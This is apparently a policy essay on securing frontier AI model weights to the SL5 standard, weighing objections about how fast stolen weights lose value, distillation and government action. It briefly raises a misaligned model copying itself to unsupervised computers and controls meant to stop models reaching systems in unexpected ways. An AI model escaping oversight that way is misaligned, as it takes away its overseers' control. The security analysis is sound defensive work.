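A rival that wants a better model than the free ones can train its own on a stronger model's answers. This technique, called distillation, requires only a customer's access to the stronger model. A thief also needs many chips to make money from a stolen model.

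Dave Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, applies this reasoning to resale. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth the more than $100 million he supposes another country might pay for them. Free models may be only a couple of months behind. A buyer like Russia could not earn the money back by selling access, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. The buyer would also learn the model's architecture from the weights, but little else about how to build the next one.

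### What the thief wants the model for

In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez put this objection to Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's study of weight theft. Nevo replied that whether stolen weights lose their value "depends on what the attacker wants to use them for". He accepted that ageing matters in economic and strategic competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible, and for that purpose it makes no difference that the developer has a better model a few months later.

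"Years" now looks too long for anyone who can download a model, and it was doubtful even when the interview came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released the month before, was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure.

Nevo's distinction still holds, and Banerjee's list of motives suggests adding to it. Stolen weights can have three kinds of value:

- *Competitive value* is the advantage of having a better model than one's rivals, whether the thief sells access to it, sells the weights or uses it to strengthen an economy.
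- *Absolute danger* is the model's ability to help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a cyberattack, once the thief has trained away its refusals.
- *Research value* is the work the model can do towards building better models.

Banerjee also mentions hacktivists who might publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that might copy itself to computers where nobody supervises it. Both cases matter mainly because they are dangerous, and an escaped model could do damage even if better models existed. He thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because the theft would harm their diplomatic relations if it came out. A developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase in a distinctive way, to help it recognise stolen copies.

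### How fast competitive value fades

METR, the evaluation group, tracks AI progress by time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unattended. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

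Suppose a thief copies the best model in the world, and the frontier's time horizon then doubles every *d* months. After *t* months, the stolen model's time horizon, as a share of the frontier's, is

2^(−*t*/*d*)

If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model stolen at the frontier can complete tasks 31% as long as the newest models can after six months, about 10% as long after a year and 1% as long after two years. For example, if frontier models can complete 27-hour tasks, a year-old model can complete tasks of about 2.7 hours.

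METR's older results provide a rough check on the formula. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Fifteen months later the best public models had time horizons nearly 12 times as long, while the formula gives 18 times. METR had changed its tasks since then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but both show a steep decline in the older model's relative time horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a slower estimate, with closed models doubling their time horizon every 5.5 months. At that rate a year-old model has 22% of the frontier's time horizon.

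A model with a tenth of another's time horizon isn't necessarily a tenth as useful, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and much paid work doesn't need the best model. But customers who want the best model will not pay a thief for last year's, so the objection is largely right that weights from a single theft soon lose their competitive value.

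The same arithmetic weakens the argument from open-weight models. If they stay four months behind and the frontier time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed model has about 1.7 times the time horizon of the best open-weight one. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio is about 2.2. Faster progress makes a stolen model outdated sooner, but it also makes each month of lead worth more while it lasts.

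### How long the danger lasts

A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. A theft stops adding danger once an equally able model is free to download, because anyone who wants to do the same harm no longer needs the stolen copy. The theft also stops adding danger once defences have improved enough to make the model's help useless.

Nevo's reply deals with the developer's next model, but free models are a harder problem for him. If an equally dangerous free model comes out four months after the theft, the thief has gained a four-month head start.

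Several groups measured the lag in 2026. Epoch AI and Raschka compared models on a broad index of ability, and Mozilla used METR's time horizons. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its own hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise an index that Epoch AI built for hacking alone.

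| What they measured | When | Lag of the best open-weight models | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, in tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Length of software tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, on an index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

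Taken at face value, these figures mean that stealing a model on the day of its release adds danger for about three to seven months, and that the period is longer for hacking than for general ability. Stealing it earlier also adds the time the developer would have kept it private. For example, if a developer uses a model internally for three months and a free model matches it four months after release, a theft on the first day of internal use adds seven months of danger.

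In one case, stolen weights would have kept their advantage for longer than the average lag suggests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Someone who copied Mythos Preview in April would still have had a better hacking model in October than anyone could download. Some of the index's scores come from only a few tests, so a five-point difference is uncertain. But AISI had warned that the earlier lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

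The measured lags may be too short for other reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Mozilla also notes that Artificial Analysis, whose index Raschka used, scores Fable 5 in its main ranking as a deployed product, in which other models step in when a safeguard blocks a request. A thief would have the weights without those safeguards.

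The table gives no lag for help with biological weapons, which could be quite different from the lags it does give. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models by filtering their training data. Some experiments greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, though one team found its filter ineffective on an open-weight OpenAI model. If filtering works and the developers of open-weight models adopt it, free models could match a stolen one in general ability but remain much less dangerous. The theft would then add danger for far longer than the general lag suggests.

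Defences can also end the danger, but they take time to build. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who already have the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Theft at the start of the lag removes that time. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws in autumn 2026, called "Black October", which gives some idea of how much work defenders have. Lambert thinks that more people and money are now going into patching the internet, and that the number of newly found flaws will take a long time to level off.

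### Distillation as a substitute for theft

The US government's main public account of distillation by foreign rivals is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory published in September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

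According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of relays called "transfer stations", which got around American companies' regional restrictions. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development, and say it made the work much faster and cut training costs.

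They say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, a rival can gain a great deal from a model without access to its weights. Fable 5 came out in early June, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish K3's weights at the end of July.

The agencies say in the advisory that DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Epoch AI dates to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it dates to the end of September. Either the period or the list must be wrong. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about how much distillation contributed to any one Chinese model.

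The usual reply to the accusation is that distillation is a standard technique. The agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful, but they object to its scale, the evasion of safeguards and the breach of the American companies' terms of use. Top-tier weight security would not prevent rivals from breaking those terms, because they use the same service as any paying customer instead of breaking into a data centre. A company could therefore spend billions on protecting its weights and still lose much of their competitive value. The agencies recommend other measures against distillation, such as spotting suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence between companies and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.

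However, distillation can copy only what a model's answers reveal, so it doesn't work on a model that the company keeps to itself. It also transfers little of an ability that classifiers block, whereas anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would get the hacking skill of Mythos 5. And the rival needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it. Distillation is therefore a better substitute for theft when the thief wants a commercial product than when the thief wants a weapon or an unreleased model that can do AI research.

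The evidence on what else distillation fails to copy is indirect, because Chinese models can lag for many reasons. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had fewer of these simulations than short tasks, and could not tell whether the model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. Mantell and Stewart report a similar weakness in office work. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

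### A stolen model that does research

Research value differs from the other two kinds because the thief keeps whatever the model helps to produce. Banerjee imagines OpenAI using an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. If a country that was behind stole the model, it could speed up its own research in the same way and overtake the leader much more easily.

Suppose the stolen model multiplies the speed of the thief's research by *m*, the best model the thief could otherwise use multiplies it by *a*, and this advantage lasts for *t* months. The thief then gains

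(*m* − *a*) × *t*

months of progress at its ordinary speed. If *m* is 5, *a* is 2 and the advantage lasts three months, the thief gains nine months. The stolen model will soon be out of date, but the thief keeps those nine months of progress. It can also use any better model it has built to speed up the next round of research, and in this way the value can compound.

Under this formula, the gain from stealing a model that the developer has already released is close to zero, because the thief can pay for access to it, which makes *a* almost as large as *m*. Banerjee therefore sees most of the research value in models that companies have not yet released.

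Today's multipliers are smaller than the one in his example. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators put most of the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace down to AI, a contribution of about 1.7 times by the AI Futures Project's estimate. If a stolen model gave a thief 1.7 and a free one gave 1.4 (an invented figure), a three-month advantage would be worth less than one month of progress. A company that expects multipliers to stay near 2 has little research value to protect, and a company that expects 5 or 10 has a great deal. (Methods can speed up a rival too, and Anthropic had METR redact most of its best evidence for that reason, but theft of know-how belongs with the objection about secrecy.)

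### How far computing power limits a thief

How much computing power a thief needs depends on the purpose of the theft, and harmful uses can be cheap. AISI calculated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic's advertised prices. Ten thousand attempts would cost $850,000. A thief's own costs might be higher or lower, but they would be far below the cost of training such a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 created working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

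Commercial use of stolen weights is expensive, as Banerjee argued, because selling access to millions of customers takes whole data centres. A thief who already owns data centres has an advantage, but still has to compete with free models and with the victim.

Research falls in between, and the evidence on it is less clear. An AI system doing research needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that someone who holds a model's weights today can use the model but not improve on it. That is plausible for a hobbyist or a small group. Whether the same holds for a state with its own AI laboratories depends on how soon a shortage of chips would cancel the benefit of extra AI researchers. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) points out that AI labour has already helped to speed up progress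 about twofold without a shortage of computing power preventing it. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such a bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. The speed-up he describes happened at Anthropic, which has enormous computing resources, so a thief with far fewer chips would probably reach a bottleneck sooner.

### Stealing more than once

The decay calculation assumes a single theft, but an intruder who stays inside a company's systems can copy each new model as it appears. Nevo cited the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, as an example of how long such access can last. Hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to a widely used program. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers targeted more than 200 of them further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. By one estimate, the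 hackers had about 14 months of undetected access.

If the frontier's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 15-fold in 14 months. A thief who stole one model at the start of that period would have about 7% of the frontier's time horizon at the end, while a thief who stole every new model would stay level with the developer throughout. Repeated theft helps the thief even if it is less frequent. A thief who copies the best model every six months has, on average, about 59% of the frontier's time horizon, and one who does so once a year has about 39%.

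Supporters of the objection can answer that repeated theft is hard because each copy is terabytes in size and each transfer risks discovery. Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after the first theft, though he would not be surprised if there were many chances. Nevo's arithmetic about insiders also supports the possibility of many chances. If 50 employees can read the weights and a company is 98% sure of each one, the chance that none leaks them is only about 36%, assuming they act independently.

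Repeated theft matters most to a thief who wants to stay competitive. A company that wants to deny a rival a lasting commercial advantage could get most of the protection it needs by detecting the first theft quickly and shutting the thief out, which may not require SL5. Quick detection helps less against someone who wants a weapon, since one copy may be enough.

### Which value the protection should deny

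People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about top-tier security because they want to keep different things from thieves. If the aim is to protect a company's commercial lead, the objection mostly succeeds. The time horizon of a single stolen copy, relative to the best current models, falls by about nine-tenths in a year. Free models are a few months behind, and distillation bypasses the security.

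If the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, the value of SL5 depends on whether developers keep releasing open-weight models. While they publish models a few months behind the frontier, SL5 delays the danger from each model by those few months, and the benefit depends on how well defenders use the time. But that lag is measured from past releases, and governments could stop future ones. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that they will ban open-weight models after the first serious AI-assisted attack. Under an effective ban, a stolen copy would stay dangerous until the ban ended or defences caught up, so someone who expects or wants such a ban has more reason to want SL5.

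The objection is weakest if the aim is to stop a rival from automating AI research. The models that matter most for this are the ones companies use internally before release, which a rival cannot download or distil. Any progress a thief makes with them remains after the weights are outdated.

If stolen weights lose their value quickly, a company needs SL5 for only a few models at a time. Once a free model can do everything dangerous that an older closed model can, the company can move the older model to cheaper protection, so it can plan for a smaller secure facility. But a stolen model is worth most when it is new, so the facility still has to be ready on the day the company finishes training a dangerous model. If security arrives five months after the model, and a free equivalent arrives a month later, the security protects the model for only that month.

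## The objection that security can be added quickly when it is needed

A company can accept that a dangerous model needs protection from its first day and still see no reason to prepare years ahead. Some people expect that once a model is plainly dangerous, a government will protect it with money, legal powers and expertise that no company has. If they are right, early work on SL5 would be a slow and expensive attempt to copy what the state already does well.

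### The case for relying on the state

The American government has guarded secrets from foreign intelligence services for decades. It keeps its most sensitive intelligence in rooms built to a directive called ICD 705, and it shields equipment so that nobody outside can read its stray radio signals. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues borrows heavily from this practice, taking its physical requirements from ICD 705 and its shielding requirements from NSA specifications.

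The draft also lists several things that a company can't get without the government. The NSA certifies a stronger grade of network encryption device than the draft requires, but only government bodies and their contractors may use it. A defence programme of trusted chip suppliers is also closed to other companies. The largest gap is in vetting staff, because private investigators can use only records that are lawfully open to them. The draft leaves open whether a company could ever vet its staff well enough for SL5 by itself. If SL5 may require government help anyway, a company has some reason to wait for that help.

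Commercial providers already run classified clouds, which are data centres reserved for secret government work. Amazon built one for the CIA under a 2013 contract worth up to $600 million. The CIA later awarded a successor contract to several companies, including Google. According to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, it was worth more than the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. AI models run on classified clouds too. In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for American intelligence agencies that has no connection to the internet. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for agencies that handle classified material.

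An emergency would also remove obstacles that now look fixed. A government could pay the whole bill, order suppliers to serve the programme first, skip competitive bidding and prioritise security clearances for key staff. Covid-19 vaccines are an encouraging precedent. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, whereas most earlier vaccines had taken many years.

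### What earlier government projects took

The CIA's first commercial cloud is a useful test because Amazon was building for one of the most demanding customers in the world. The agency asked for bids in 2012 and chose Amazon early in 2013. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reports that IBM, which lost, protested the decision and that the Government Accountability Office agreed with it in part. The dispute went to court, where a judge ended it in October 2013. The cloud went online less than ten months later, around the start of August 2014 (Nextgov, *CIA's Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live*, 2014).

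The whole process took about two years, and the legal dispute accounted for most of 2013. A government in a hurry could have avoided the dispute, so ten months is a fairer measure of the work, which supports the objection. But Amazon was building a private copy of a cloud it already ran for the public, and the system was far from full capacity when it opened. The intelligence agencies, each of which had a say in approving the system, still had to work out what to move there.

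Nobody has a design for an SL5 AI data centre that a contractor could copy. IFP says that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against a top state's priority operations. Installing AI hardware is slow even without special security. Futurum Group's *62% of Data Center Semiconductor Buyers Take 4 or More Months* (2026), a survey of 824 people who make decisions about data-centre chips, found that only 6.2% could get a new cluster working within two months of buying it, and about 7% needed nine months or more.

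Microsoft said it had spent about 18 months preparing its system for the intelligence agencies, compared with Amazon's ten months. The agencies still had to test and approve Microsoft's system after it was switched on.

Governments also lose secrets. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave two examples in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Chinese hackers obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into the less secure companies that helped build it. They also took about 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

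The hackers went through suppliers and a personnel database, so neither theft shows that a well-run classified network fails. But an AI company also has many suppliers, and the draft SL5 standard would have each company collect disclosures from its staff on a form modelled on the government's. A foreign intelligence service would want those files too.

### What takes weeks, months and years

Thiergart and colleagues built the first version of their draft around requirements that take years to meet, such as construction and hardware. They write that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 therefore "requires starting now". A company could put other parts of SL5 in place much sooner, at least in rough form. The table sorts the main parts by how long they would probably take in an emergency. The sorting is approximate, since nobody has yet built all of SL5.

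| Time needed | What a company or government could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Fewer people with access to the weights; two-person approval; armed guards; a software cap on outgoing data | Limits that hold even when an intruder controls the software |
| Months | Background checks and interviews; closer monitoring of staff; an isolated network for a finished model | Staff with long experience of working under these rules |
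| Years | Shielded buildings; AI chips with built-in protections; vetted supply chains; trained custodians for the weights | Reliable ways to detect poisoned data, which remain a research problem |

The quick measures would stop some thieves, which is partly why the objection is plausible, but they are weaker than the SL5 versions. Engineers can set an egress limit in software within weeks, but an intruder who controls that software can lift it. At SL5 the limit is a physical restriction on how much data the connection can carry, so it works even if nobody notices the theft.

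Staff then have to fit all their legitimate work under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the processing next to the weights, for example by removing a model's long intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. A company would have to rebuild many of its research tools around the cap, which takes longer than installing the cap itself.

Vetting takes months because investigators have to talk to people. The draft sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form, and investigators interview staff in the top two levels and people who know them. Only staff at the top level may enter the guarded area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An emergency could shorten the wait, but US Top Secret clearances have typically taken many months.

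Monitoring also takes more than buying software. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how closely a company may watch its employees under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. Monitoring methods that work on an ordinary corporate network may fail at the data volumes of an AI data centre, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

The buildings take years to construct. The walls, floor and ceiling of a guarded area have to form one unbroken barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them, and engineers should include the radio shielding in the design from the start. The racks that hold the weights need a further enclosure that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The draft would let a company's own chief security officer certify the building, so the company would not have to wait for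 a government inspector. But Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

Chips may be the hardest part to add quickly. In an SL5 system the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer still can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues judge that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their memory protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip security doesn't account for physical attacks.

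Chip designers have to add the missing features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Even a government that puts itself first in the queue for chips can't add features to chips that already exist. A possible workaround is to let the chips run only a small set of programs that engineers have checked in advance. This needs no help from the chip maker but complicates everyday work.

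Some of the security work can't be scheduled. Text, code or images brought in from outside can carry hidden attacks that corrupt a model or its research, and the best available detectors don't stop sophisticated attackers. Money can fund more research on this problem, but nobody can say when it will succeed.

### A national sprint

The most developed plan for government action is Sella Nevo's proposal, published by IFP, for a national sprint of two to three years. The White House's National Security Council and its science office would coordinate the work. The NSA would help AI companies audit their software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools for rewriting insecure code and for proving mathematically that code is safe. Other agencies would design a way to screen AI staff, possibly with exemptions from employment law, for which the rules at nuclear plants are a precedent.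 Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using undisclosed flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords.

Nevo's sprint uses the same powers that the objection relies on, but he wants the government to use them before the emergency. He writes that if national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, "we'd still be years away" from being able to do it.

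His estimate of years is in line with others. Ladish, citing RAND, said in 2024 that the research for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he hoped that was wrong. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. All three figures come from people who want the work to start early, and who have reason to overestimate the time needed so that the work looks urgent, or to underestimate it so that the work looks achievable.

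The software part of these estimates may now be too long because of AI. Nevo notes that a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code, too many for human engineers to audit in any reasonable time. Models that can complete a day's skilled programming on their own can now do much of that auditing. They can't speed up construction much, and even a finished chip design takes months to manufacture.

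Starting now may be too late for the first dangerous models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's host organisation expects that on the current path SL5 will arrive after AI has automated AI research. Forecasters now put that automation in 2027, and Karnofsky doubts that a company can reach the goal in time. But a government that began only after the alarm would finish even later.

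### Running a model and training one

Classified clouds are weaker evidence for the objection than they appear, because agencies use them to run finished models. A finished model needs only a small share of the number of chips used to train it. It seldom changes and needs little from outside except its users' requests, so its operators can isolate it.

These clouds protect the agencies' questions and documents rather than the model's weights. When Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network, the same model went on serving the public from ordinary data centres, so a thief who wanted the weights had no need to attack the classified copy. To protect the weights, a government would have to put every copy behind the same defences, including the copies that serve the public.

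Training is harder to protect. A large training run uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months while engineers change the code and bring in new data. It regularly saves checkpoints so that work can resume after a failure, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards don't sufficiently cover protecting the integrity of checkpoints or controlling who can access them.

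The draft SL5 standard shows how much would have to change. Every system that reads the weights sits in an enclave, a sealed part of the network inside a single building. Engineers can't try out code there as they write it, because each program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Enclaves in different buildings can't connect by network, and any transfer above the egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

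A company that spreads its training over several sites might find this rule impossible to follow. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead train separately and exchange their results on physical drives once a day. They may relax the rule if someone shows that long-distance links can withstand attacks by a top state.

A government could therefore probably move one finished model into a secure building within months, if a suitable building existed, such as one of the pilot sites in Nevo's plan. But it could not move the training of the next model there so quickly, and as the previous section argued, a new unreleased model is worth the most to a state that wants to speed up its own AI research.

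### What governments have arranged

American policy in 2026 has focused more on how AI models behave than on preventing their theft. In June President Trump signed an executive order whose stated aims include protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order's main measures do not require developers to protect their weights. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* lists those measures as a cybersecurity clearinghouse, better defences for federal agencies, a hiring programme and a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release.

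On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published five after meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

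By 31 December 2026 each company will:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

None of the five commitments mentions model weights. The controls concern what the models do, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor might decide to look at theft too, since a thief copying a model would face some of the same barriers as a model copying itself out. But nothing requires this, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

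In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the security guidance that American organisations follow, held a workshop on AI data centres. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a data-centre security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST also released its own draft framework and took comments on it until 25 September. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, points out that regulators have often come to expect organisations to follow NIST's publications. Such guidance would save time in an emergency, because officials would know what to ask for, but the security itself would still have to be bought and built.

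Security experts say the government and AI companies still need to form a partnership. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. A partnership to pay for security that no single company could manage ranked sixth in importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, and both are main technical parts of SL5. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for that reason.

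### A rescue that comes too late

The government's powers can protect a model's weights only if it uses them before the weights are stolen. Suppose a developer trains a model that greatly speeds up AI research and uses it internally, with security that can stop criminals but not states. A foreign intelligence service copies the weights in the second month. In the fourth month officials see what the model can do, declare an emergency, and send guards, money and NSA engineers. The developer's next models are then well protected, but the foreign state already has the model that speeds up AI research.

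Adding security after a model has been stolen may even leave the developer worse off in one respect. Strict new rules would slow its researchers just as a rival starts to catch up with the help of the stolen model. Officials who wanted a slower, more careful approach would then find it harder to argue for one. Had the security been ready earlier, the country would have had a longer lead, which it could have used to proceed more carefully or to negotiate.

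An example with invented numbers illustrates how much preparation could reduce the risk of theft. Suppose a state has a 2% chance each month of stealing the model. The government takes three months to recognise the danger and one more to impose quick measures, which halve the monthly chance. Finished SL5 protection reduces it to almost nothing. The total chance of theft is about 12% if years of preparation let the government switch on SL5 six months after recognising the danger, and about 35% if it has to start from nothing and needs three years.

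Preparation cuts the risk by about two-thirds in this example. Most of the remaining 12% risk comes from the first four months, before anyone acts. Better preparation can't reduce that part unless someone also raises the alarm sooner.

The objection assumes that the emergency will be clear, and the recent argument over cryptography suggests that it may not be. The day after the NSA's warning about the AI companies' discoveries, the White House said that officials and companies had reaffirmed the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, but an official could have cited the NSA's warning to justify spending billions at once or the White House's statement to justify waiting.

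A forced pause could secure the weights without any new buildings, because weights that nobody is using are much easier to protect than weights spread across thousands of chips. The government could order the developer to shut the model down, encrypt the weights and store them on disconnected drives in a vault the government already guards. That would take days or weeks. People who trust the government to act in time can reasonably argue that this option makes the long lead time of an SL5 data centre matter much less.

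The pause would have to begin before the weights were stolen and last until the security was ready. That might take six months after years of preparation, or three years without it. With open-weight models only months behind, a three-year pause would give up the whole lead unless foreign developers stopped too. While the weights were locked away, nobody could study the model's safety or use it to repair software. A government would be under strong pressure to end the pause early and accept the risk of theft.

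Hardening a network also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside it.

### Buying the slowest part in advance

If teams can work on every part of SL5 at the same time, the whole takes as long as its slowest part:

*L* = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

where *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the lead times of the separate parts. This suggests a compromise. A company could buy the slowest part now and leave everything else until the government or its own tests raise the alarm. Covid vaccines worked partly in this way. Scientists had studied the messenger-RNA method for decades, and the American government paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished.

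The compromise of building only the slowest part in advance works only if that part is much slower than the rest. Suppose a shielded building takes 36 months, chips with the right protections take 30, trained and vetted staff take 12, and new access rules take one. A company that starts everything on the day of the alarm waits 36 months. If it has already put up the building, at great expense, it still waits 30 months for the chips. If it has the chips too, it waits 12 months, so most of the time saved comes from the second purchase.

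Some parts are also easier to buy separately than others, and chip features are the best candidate. A developer needs to persuade chip makers to include them, which costs far less than construction, and every chip of that design then has the protection, whether or not anyone uses it. This purchase is also the easiest to miss, because the developer has to make it during the design phase.

A building is harder to buy on its own, because its design depends on decisions that a company would put off if it waited to add security. Thiergart and colleagues say the choice of ICD 705 rules depends on whether the company mainly fears theft of its weights or also fears sabotage and the loss of its research methods. Retrofitting an existing site could be faster, and Nevo wants the government to study which sites would be suitable.

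Trained staff are the hardest part to get in advance, because a company can't stockpile them and they learn to work in an isolated facility by working in one. This is the main argument for a small pilot site, which would also test whether the chips, building and rules work together before anyone relies on them.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. In that sense the Task Force agrees that security can be added quickly, but only after someone has spent years on the slow parts. The disagreement is about how much of that work has to come first. If chip features and a pilot site are enough, a company or government can put off the large buildings until the danger is clearer, but if the slow parts depend on one another too closely to separate, the whole programme has to start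 early. A working pilot would help to settle this, but so far pilots have only been proposed.

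## The objection that one company cannot do it alone

A company that reached SL5 early would protect only its own models. Several companies train models of similar strength, so a state that failed to break into one could try another. People who raise this objection think that a company that pays for top-tier security when its rivals don't will fall behind them and do little to stop states from getting a dangerous model.

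Holden Karnofsky has made this case in the most detail. In 2023 he worked with METR on responsible scaling policies, in which a company ties its safety measures to what its models can do, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time. 80,000 Hours' July 2025 podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, notes that he has a large financial stake in the company because his wife is its president and one of its founders. This gives him a reason to want Anthropic to keep developing AI at full speed, so his premises need support from people without such a stake.

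### The case against going first

Karnofsky's first premise, discussed in the section on forecasts, is that a company can't secure its weights against state-backed thieves within about two years without a pause or something close to it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he adds that the pause could last years, and that putting security first could mean offering models only in very limited settings.

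Karnofsky's second premise is that rivals would not pause too. He thinks some companies want to press on because they either don't believe in the risks or accept them, and that they would welcome a rival's pause as a better chance to win and to recruit. He therefore rejects the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by pressing on. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly.

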